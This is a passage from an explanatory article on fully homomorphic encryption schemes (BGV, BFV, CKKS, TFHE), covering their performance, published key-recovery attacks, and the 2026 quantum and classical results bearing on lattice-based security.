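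Brakerski and Vaikuntanathan also found a way to bootstrap without squashing. The difficulty of decryption depends on the length of the secret and the size of q. Relinearization can shorten the secret, because t may be a much shorter list than s, and scaling the numbers down reduces q. The server can therefore compute with long ciphertexts and convert the result to a short one just before bootstrapping. The short ciphertext has little room for further operations, but the server only has to decrypt it homomorphically. In a revised version of their paper, they describe the scheme as leveled unless one also assumes a weak form of circular security.

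### BGV

In the BGV scheme, the server reduces the modulus after every multiplication instead of once at the end. Brakerski, Gentry and Vaikuntanathan called this modulus switching in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption without Bootstrapping* (2012). To switch from an odd modulus q to a smaller odd modulus p, the server multiplies each number in the ciphertext by p/q and rounds the result to the nearest whole number with the same parity as the original number.

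In the example, the server can switch from 1,111 to 101 by dividing by 11. The ciphertext (280, 601) becomes about (25.5, 54.6), which rounds to (26, 55). The owner computes 55 − 2·26 = 3, which is odd, so the message is still 1. The noise has fallen from 41 to 3, and the server has not used any key. The secret must be small because decryption multiplies the rounding errors by it.

Although the modulus has shrunk about as much as the noise, the smaller noise helps at the next multiplication. If the server multiplied two ciphertexts with noise 41, the result would have noise 1,681, and decryption modulo 1,111 could fail. With noise 3, the result would have noise 9, well within the limit for modulus 101.

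Brakerski and colleagues count the levels as follows. Let fresh ciphertexts have noise x, and let the modulus be x^k. Without switching, each level squares the noise, so it reaches the modulus after about log k levels. If the server divides both by x after each level, the noise returns to x every time and the modulus lasts for about k levels. For k = 16:

| Levels of multiplication | Noise without switching (modulus x¹⁶) | Noise with switching | Modulus with switching |
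|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x² | x | x¹⁵ |
| 2 | x⁴ | x | x¹⁴ |
| 3 | x⁸ | x | x¹³ |
| 4 | x¹⁶, too large | x | x¹² |
| 14 | – | x | x² |

BGV is therefore a leveled scheme that doesn't need bootstrapping. Each extra level makes the starting modulus longer, which requires a larger dimension for the same security. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the work per gate grows as λ·L³ for L levels and security against attacks of 2^λ steps, compared with at least λ^3.5 for earlier schemes. For very deep circuits, Brakerski and colleagues brought bootstrapping back "as an optimization", which they acknowledged was ironic. Bootstrapping makes the work per gate about λ² regardless of depth.

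Replacing 2e with te lets the message m be any whole number modulo t, instead of only a bit. The loan company can pack 1,000 balances into one ciphertext and 1,000 interest rates into another, and the server can calculate every interest payment with a single multiplication. The answers are exact if t is larger than all of them.

### BFV

BFV handles the same kind of data as BGV but puts the message in the high-order bits. Brakerski's *Fully Homomorphic Encryption without Modulus Switching from Classical GapSVP* (2012) introduced the idea for LWE, and Fan and Vercauteren's *Somewhat Practical Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2012) adapted it to Ring-LWE. Encryption first multiplies a message m modulo t by Δ, which is q/t rounded down, so that decryption gives Δm + e. The owner then divides by Δ and rounds to recover m.

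With q = 1,000 and t = 10, Δ is 100, so a message m is encoded as 100m plus noise. Suppose two ciphertexts contain 304 and 195, which are 3 with noise 4 and 2 with noise −5. Their product is 59,280, and dividing by 100 gives about 593, which is 6 with noise −7. The −7 comes from multiplying each noise by the other message, 4·2 − 5·3. The two noises also multiply each other, but the division reduces their product from −20 to −0.2.

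The server does this scaling on the ciphertexts, without seeing the numbers inside. Each level then multiplies the noise by a roughly constant factor, which depends on the degree of the polynomials, the size of the secret and t, but not on how noisy the ciphertexts already are. The modulus can therefore stay the same throughout the computation. Deeper circuits still need a longer modulus, because each level adds a fixed number of bits to the noise.

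Fan and Vercauteren relinearize with a single secret, so the published key contains s² hidden under s itself. This again requires a weak form of circular security.

### CKKS

Exact arithmetic is awkward for measurements and statistics. If two numbers have four decimal places, their exact product has eight, and multiplying two such products gives sixteen. An ordinary program rounds after each step, but rounding inside BGV or BFV takes nearly as much computation as bootstrapping. Without rounding, the modulus must grow exponentially with multiplicative depth.

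*Homomorphic Encryption for Arithmetic of Approximate Numbers* (Cheon, Kim and colleagues, 2017) solved this by treating the noise as another rounding error. Its scheme, CKKS, encrypts a real number z so that decryption gives Δz + e, where Δ is a scale such as 10,000 and e is the noise. The owner divides by Δ to recover z, accepting that the last digits are inexact.

After a multiplication the scale is Δ², and the server restores it to Δ by dividing the ciphertext and its modulus by Δ, a step called rescaling. Rescaling resembles modulus switching, but it also rounds the message. For example, suppose Δ is 10,000 and a loan of 5.25 thousand dollars grows by 8 percent. Before the multiplication, the loan might decrypt to 52,503 and the growth factor 1.08 to 10,798. Their product is 566,927,394, which rescaling turns into 56,693, or $5,669.30. The exact answer is $5,670. An error of this size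 is acceptable in a forecast but not in accounting, and a larger scale would reduce it.

Cheon and colleagues proved that CKKS loses at most one bit more precision than ordinary floating-point arithmetic. For a product of 16 numbers with 20 bits of precision each, this means 15 correct bits instead of 16. Like BGV, CKKS uses up a fixed part of the modulus at each level.

The server can only add and multiply, so it approximates other functions with polynomials. Cheon and colleagues tested this on an ordinary 2.9 GHz processor, with about 4,000 numbers in a ciphertext and an 80-bit security level, which is low by today's standards. Evaluating a degree-seven approximation of the logistic function, which statisticians use to predict disease, took less than 0.79 seconds for all the numbers, or 0.19 milliseconds each. CKKS suits neural networks because they consist mostly of sums and products of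 approximate numbers and tolerate small errors.

Deep networks use up the modulus, so they need bootstrapping, which researchers added to CKKS in 2018. Bootstrapping makes the modulus large again but does not restore lost precision. *Improved Bootstrapping for Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* (Chen, Song and Chillotti) soon reduced bootstrapping time from about 1 second to 0.01 seconds per number.

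### TFHE

Polynomials are poor at comparisons, because a yes-or-no answer jumps suddenly from 0 to 1. TFHE handles these better. It descends from a scheme that Craig Gentry, Amit Sahai and Brent Waters published in 2013, in which a ciphertext is a matrix C that satisfies C·s = m·s + e. Multiplying two such matrices multiplies their messages, with no relinearization:

C₁·C₂·s = m₁m₂·s + (m₂e₁ + C₁e₂).

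The brackets contain the new noise. The old noise e₁ is multiplied only by the bit m₂, and e₂ is multiplied by C₁, whose entries the scheme keeps small. If C₁ is the running result of a long calculation and C₂ is always fresh, each step adds about the same amount of noise instead of multiplying the existing noise.

Decryption is a long calculation of this kind, since b − ⟨a, s⟩ has one term for each number in the secret. Alperin-Sheriff and Peikert's *Faster Bootstrapping with Polynomial Error* (2014) used a simpler variant of the 2013 scheme for bootstrapping. Ducas and Micciancio's *FHEW* (2015) then sped this up, refreshing the result of a simple bit operation in half a second on a personal computer.

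In bootstrapping of this type, the server writes a table into the coefficients of a polynomial and rotates it by b − ⟨a, s⟩ places, using the fact that multiplying by x moves each coefficient one place along. It first rotates the table by b places. Then, for each bit of the secret s, it rotates the table back by the matching number in a if the bit is 1, and otherwise leaves it alone. The bits are encrypted, so the server does not learn which happened. The first coefficient is then an encryption of the table entry at position b − ⟨a, s⟩.

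To square a number from 0 to 3, for instance, the table could be

0 0 0 1 1 1 4 4 4 9 9 9.

The number 2 corresponds to position 7, counting from 0, and noise may shift this to 6 or 8. All three positions contain a 4, so the lookup removes the old noise and squares the number in one operation. Chillotti, Joye and Paillier used this to evaluate arbitrary functions in *Programmable Bootstrapping Enables Efficient Homomorphic Inference of Deep Neural Networks*. A table of zeros followed by ones compares a number with a threshold, which is what the loan company needs to count its loans over $5,000. But each additional bit of input roughly doubles the size of the table, so programs split larger numbers into digits of a few bits.

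Chillotti, Gama and colleagues introduced TFHE in *Faster fully homomorphic encryption* (2016). They replaced the product of two matrices with the product of a matrix and an ordinary LWE ciphertext, which takes less computation. This brought bootstrapping below 0.1 seconds and reduced the bootstrapping key from 1 gigabyte to 24 megabytes.

The schemes compare as follows:

| Scheme | Data | What limits depth | Bootstrapping | Typical use |
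|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGV | Whole numbers modulo t, many per ciphertext | Number of moduli to switch through | Possible but slow, often avoided | Exact sums and products over large tables |
| BFV | Same as BGV | Length of the fixed modulus | Same as BGV | Same as BGV |
| CKKS | Approximate real numbers, thousands per ciphertext | Modulus used up by rescaling | Refreshes thousands of numbers at once | Statistics, neural networks |
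| TFHE | Bits or whole numbers of a few bits | Nothing, if the server bootstraps regularly | Fast, and applies a lookup table | Comparisons, logic, branching programs |

### Speed

In 2012, when Fan and Vercauteren asked whether any of the schemes was practical, their answer was "simply 'no'". The latest implementation they knew of had taken eight days to encrypt a single block of data homomorphically with AES, a standard cipher. Two years later, bootstrapping in HElib, a software library for BGV, took about six minutes, which Ducas and Micciancio reduced to half a second. The first TFHE library, *Fast Fully Homomorphic Encryption Library over the Torus* (2016), evaluated a gate in about 13 milliseconds on one processor core. On a graphics processor, bootstrapping a 4-bit message now takes less than a millisecond, according to *Bootstrapping TFHE ciphertexts in less than one millisecond*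 by Zama, a company that develops TFHE software.

These times are not directly comparable, because TFHE bootstrapping refreshes one small value, while BGV or CKKS bootstrapping refreshes a whole packed ciphertext. *A Scalable Multi-GPU Framework for Encrypted Large-Model Inference* (Jayashankar and colleagues, 2025) reports a CKKS bootstrapping time of 7.5 milliseconds on graphics processors. The system ran the 8-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3 on encrypted input in 134 seconds.

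On November 30, 2026, the Belgian company Belfort released Bel-0, a public preview of Llama 3.1 8B running on encrypted data. The company's announcement, *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026), gives a speed of about two tokens per second on eight Nvidia B200 chips, where a token is a word or part of one. The *Current limitations* page of Belfort's white paper gives 1.7, so an answer of 100 tokens takes about a minute. *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Bel-0 uses CKKS and is about 70 times slower than a normal chatbot. Bel-0 runs all 32 layers of the model and chooses each next token under encryption. A prompt can have at most 128 tokens, and the prompt and answer together can have at most 513.

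The preview does not yet keep anyone's data private. According to Belfort's list of limitations, all users share one secret key, and the white paper includes the seed that generates it. Anyone who intercepts a ciphertext can therefore decrypt it, although De Poorter writes that only the user holds the key. Belfort tells users to submit only test data. The company chose a shared key because each secret key requires about 45 gigabytes of additional keys on the server for operations such as bootstrapping. Testers have already run the system with their own keys, and Belfort plans individual keys for later releases.

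Even with individual keys, the server would see when a request arrives, from which network address and how large it is. Users would also have no proof that the server ran the right computation. It could run a different model and return a valid encryption of that model's answer.

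## What the security of these schemes rests on

Semantic security protects data from a server that sees only ciphertexts. It doesn't stop the server from altering them or cover what happens when the owner shares a decrypted result. That protection holds only if LWE or Ring-LWE is hard. In November 2026, Ring-LWE turned out to be much easier in theory for large quantum computers than cryptographers had believed.

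### Altered ciphertexts and private functions

Some ordinary public-key schemes stay secure even if the attacker can request the decryption of every ciphertext except the target. No homomorphic scheme can, because the attacker can alter the target ciphertext and request the decryption of the result. If the owner has published the secret key encrypted under itself for bootstrapping, the attacker can even request the decryption of that key. Canetti and colleagues (2017) built homomorphic schemes that are secure if the attacker loses access to decryption before receiving the target ciphertext, but the schemes in common use don't have this property.

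An attacker may not need a decryption service. If the loan company asks its server to repeat a calculation whenever the answer looks wrong, a dishonest server could alter ciphertexts and learn something about the decrypted values from each repeat request.

Like the users of Bel-0, the company has no proof that the server ran the right computation. Gennaro, Gentry and Parno (2010) combined homomorphic encryption with garbled circuits so that the owner can check an answer with less work than it would take to compute it. Such checks add work to a computation that is already slow.

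The returned ciphertext may also reveal the server's function, which matters if the function is private, such as a lender's formula for scoring borrowers. In the integer scheme with p = 101, the number 712 is an encryption of 1 with noise 5. If the server multiplies it by a private weight of 7, it returns 4,984. The owner should learn only that the answer is odd, but can divide 4,984 by 101 to get a remainder of 35, then divide 35 by the original noise of 5 to get the weight.

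A scheme has circuit privacy if the returned ciphertext reveals nothing about the function beyond its result. In his dissertation, Gentry achieved this by having the server add an encryption of 0 with enough noise to hide the noise from the computation. This requires a larger modulus. Ducas and Stehlé (2016) instead alternate adding smaller amounts of noise with bootstrapping, and each round makes the ciphertext less dependent on how it was computed.

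### How shared results can reveal the key

*On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* (Li and Micciancio, 2021) shows that the noise in decrypted CKKS results can reveal the secret key. A decrypted result still contains its noise, so anyone who has both the result and its ciphertext can remove the noise from the LWE equation.

For example, let q = 1,111 and s = 3, and suppose the message is 50 and the noise is 2. With a = 200, the ciphertext is (200, 652), and the owner decrypts it to 52. If the owner tells the server 52, the server can subtract it from 652 to get 200s = 600 modulo 1,111, which gives s = 3. If the owner had shared the exact message, 50, the server would have got 200s ≈ 602 modulo 1,111, and solving this as an exact equation would give the wrong secret, 103. With real ciphertexts, a single polynomial equation is usually enough to find every coefficient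 of the secret.

Li and Micciancio recovered keys from four major libraries' implementations of CKKS after ordinary computations such as means and variances. Their attack uses decrypted results, which the adversary in the IND-CPA game never sees, so CKKS is still semantically secure. Li and Micciancio therefore proposed a stronger game, IND-CPA-D, in which the adversary also sees the decrypted results of computations on honestly encrypted data.

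The owner can prevent the attack by adding fresh random noise to each result before sharing it, though this makes the result less precise. Li, Micciancio and colleagues (2022) calculated how much noise is enough. Guo and colleagues (2024) then recovered keys from software that had chosen the amount based on a computation's typical noise instead of its worst-case noise.

*Attacks Against the IND-CPA-D Security of Exact FHE Schemes* (Cheon, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extended the attack to exact schemes, which had seemed safe because they round the noise away. To save time, many implementations had used parameters under which decryption occasionally fails. An attacker can choose a computation that brings the noise close to the limit for correct decryption, so that each failure shows that the noise exceeded it. With enough failures, the attacker can work out the noise and then the key. Cheon,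 Choe and colleagues carried out this attack on BFV and simulated it for TFHE. The remedy is to make failures extremely rare, and Zama has since set the default failure probability in its TFHE library to at most 2⁻¹²⁸.

### The evidence for LWE and Ring-LWE

None of these attacks solves LWE. The theoretical evidence that LWE is hard begins with Regev's 2005 proof that any efficient algorithm for random LWE problems can be turned into an efficient quantum algorithm for finding fairly short vectors in every lattice. So if finding such vectors is hard for quantum computers in even some lattices, random LWE problems are hard too.

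The proof starts with long lattice vectors, which are easy to find. The LWE algorithm uses them to find the nearest point in a related lattice called the dual. A quantum computer can use this procedure to produce shorter vectors in the original lattice. Repeating the two steps shortens the vectors until they are within a modest factor of the shortest possible.

For Ring-LWE, Lyubashevsky, Peikert and Regev proved a similar theorem that covers only ideal lattices, so Ring-LWE could be easy even if LWE is hard. Cramer, Ducas and Wesolowski (2017) showed that a quantum computer can efficiently find vectors at most about 2^√n times as long as the shortest in many ideal lattices. These vectors are too long to break Ring-LWE, but no comparable algorithm was known for general lattices.

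The theorems don't determine how large the parameters must be. Regev's theorem also requires errors with a typical size of about √n or more, whereas BGV, BFV and CKKS libraries usually use about 3.2. Designers therefore choose parameters by estimating how much computation the best known attacks would need.

These attacks search for an unusually short vector in a lattice built from the ciphertext or public key. The most practical ones essentially ignore the algebraic structure, as Ryan (2026) notes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*. The search gets harder as the ring degree n, the number of coefficients in each polynomial, increases, and easier as the modulus q increases relative to the errors. At a fixed security level, doubling n allows q to have about twice as many bits.

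A table in the *Homomorphic Encryption Standard* (Albrecht and colleagues, 2018), which Microsoft's SEAL library uses for its defaults, includes this row for 128-bit security, meaning that the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps:

| Ring degree n | Coefficients of the secret | Typical error | Longest modulus q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | −1, 0 or 1 | 3.2 | 438 bits |

If each CKKS multiplication uses up 40 bits, a 438-bit modulus allows at most ten in a row, and fewer in practice because relinearization needs some of the bits.

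The 2018 document came from a group of researchers and companies, not an official standards body. The international bodies ISO and IEC standardized Paillier's scheme and a version of ElGamal's in 2019. Their standard for fully homomorphic encryption, ISO/IEC 28033, covers all four schemes and was still a draft in 2025.

### The quantum algorithm of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices with results that its Claude models had found. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) notes that the papers come with proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The main result is a quantum algorithm for module lattices, whose points are lists of k polynomials, where k is called the rank. Ring-LWE leads to module lattices of low rank, and Module-LWE, a variant whose secret is a short list of polynomials,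 leads to somewhat higher ranks.

The algorithm works over power-of-two cyclotomic rings, in which xⁿ = −1 and n is a power of two. Most homomorphic encryption libraries use these rings because they allow fast multiplication. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as n^(poly(k)·log n), where poly(k) is some polynomial in the rank k. For a fixed rank, this is quasi-polynomial, meaning that it grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than exponentially.

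The attack is far from practical. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the post-quantum standards for key exchange and signatures from the US standards agency NIST. The group calls this scale "galactic". Earlier attacks need much less computation but are also out of reach. CIRG nevertheless thinks it reasonable to expect improvements soon.

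Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, wrote just before the paper came out that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". In *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026), he expected the field to fall back on LWE without the extra structure and recalled asking years earlier why the standards had not accepted its larger keys. In an update after reading the paper, quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), he added that the computation required is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank. The effect on encryption might therefore depend strongly on whether someone can reduce the dependence on the rank.

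*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) is more reassuring. Goldwasser wrote that threatening today's systems would take quantum resources of "astronomical proportions" and that the foundations of digital security are not crumbling. Goldwasser, who introduced semantic security with Micali, also co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells homomorphic encryption. Her statement about resources agrees with CIRG's estimate and doesn't contradict Aaronson, who also saw no imminent danger. He argued that the theoretical case for Ring-LWE against quantum computers had failed, and that later work often reduces impractical resource requirements.

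Anthropic told CIRG that it had found no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice scheme and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. How much this shows depends on how thoroughly Anthropic searched, and CIRG asked AI companies to disclose what they had tried and how much effort they had spent. Other results in the papers strengthen the theoretical foundations of unstructured lattices, and CIRG counts all this as meaningful evidence for their security.

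### Slightly faster classical attacks

A separate line of attack needs no quantum computer. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true, takes at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables and some constant c > 0. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with a slightly subexponential algorithm, which takes about 2^(n·log log n/√log n) steps, up to a constant in the exponent, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

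Cryptographers soon applied the method to structured lattices. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote at Nigel Smart's prompting, rewrites a Ring-LWE equation as a network of constraints on single bits. The main version of the attack assumes that the secret's coefficients are all 0 or 1, the modulus is a power of two, and the errors are uniform over a known interval. It runs in subexponential time only if that interval is very narrow.

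This gives no advantage at realistic sizes. For example, if n is 16,384 and each error takes one of eight values, Smart's formula with the hidden constant set to 1 gives about 2^20,000 steps, more than the 2^16,384 needed to try every binary secret. BGV, BFV and CKKS usually also allow coefficients of −1 and use bell-shaped errors, although the paper has extensions in both directions. TFHE often uses binary secrets and a power-of-two modulus, but its errors are typically spread over thousands of values or more.

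### Consequences for the four schemes

CIRG's estimate of the resources an attack needs is for NIST's standards, so the consequences for homomorphic encryption have to be inferred from the algorithm's general running time. This inference is somewhat uncertain because the algorithm solves only some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, and Ryan warns that the modulus, the size of the errors and the rank all strongly affect whether an attack succeeds. Homomorphic schemes use a much longer modulus than NIST's standards.

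BGV, BFV and CKKS typically use a single long polynomial as the secret and increase n to allow more depth. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and increase the rank for more security. The quantum algorithm's advantage appears as n grows at a fixed rank, so in theory it applies more directly to the homomorphic schemes.

This doesn't make them easier to break today. If the attack takes more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations at n = 256 and only n changes, the formula gives more than 2³⁰⁰⁰ at n = 16,384, because the exponent grows with the square of log n. The lower rank would reduce that figure, and the longer modulus might too.

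However, increasing n would help less if the algorithm improved. Doubling n without changing q roughly doubles the number of bits of security against earlier attacks. Against the new algorithm, doubling n from 16,384 to 32,768 raises log n only from 14 to 15, which adds about 15 percent to the exponent. Raising the rank, by using several shorter polynomials in place of one long one, should help more, but each ciphertext would then have fewer slots and relinearization would take more work.

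TFHE encrypts its data with plain LWE, but its security also depends on a ring-based key. Its bootstrapping key contains the bits of the LWE secret encrypted under that ring-based key, usually with n around 1,000 or 2,000. Anyone who breaks the ring-based key can decrypt those bits and then all the data.

For key exchange, CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine schemes with different mathematical foundations so that an attacker has to break them all. Homomorphic encryption lacks this safeguard because a server can't compute on homomorphic ciphertexts through an extra layer of ordinary encryption, and all four practical schemes depend on lattices. The server could store ciphertexts now and decrypt them decades later if a better algorithm and a large enough quantum computer exist by then.

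The fallback is to base homomorphic encryption on plain LWE, as Brakerski and Vaikuntanathan did in 2011. Two recent claims of fast quantum algorithms for plain LWE have failed. Chen (2024) announced one in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* and withdrew the claim within days. Daniel Simon announced another in August 2026, but Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry proved the same month that his algorithm cannot work, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026).

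Classical attacks have improved somewhat. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm that solves plain LWE in about 2^(n/ln ln n) steps, up to a constant in the exponent, for certain combinations of modulus and error. The improvement is tiny at practical sizes, since ln ln n is only about 1.9 for n = 1,024.

The main drawback of plain LWE is the size of its ciphertexts and keys. With the parameters in the table above, BGV can pack 16,384 numbers into one Ring-LWE ciphertext, at about 110 bytes per number. A basic LWE ciphertext of the same dimension and modulus takes about 900 kilobytes for a single number. Relinearization would need an encryption of every product of two secret numbers, or about 120 terabytes of keys even before the owner adds the extra multiples that keep the noise small. A practical version would therefore need a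 much smaller dimension and frequent bootstrapping, as in Alperin-Sheriff and Peikert's 2014 method, which works with plain LWE.
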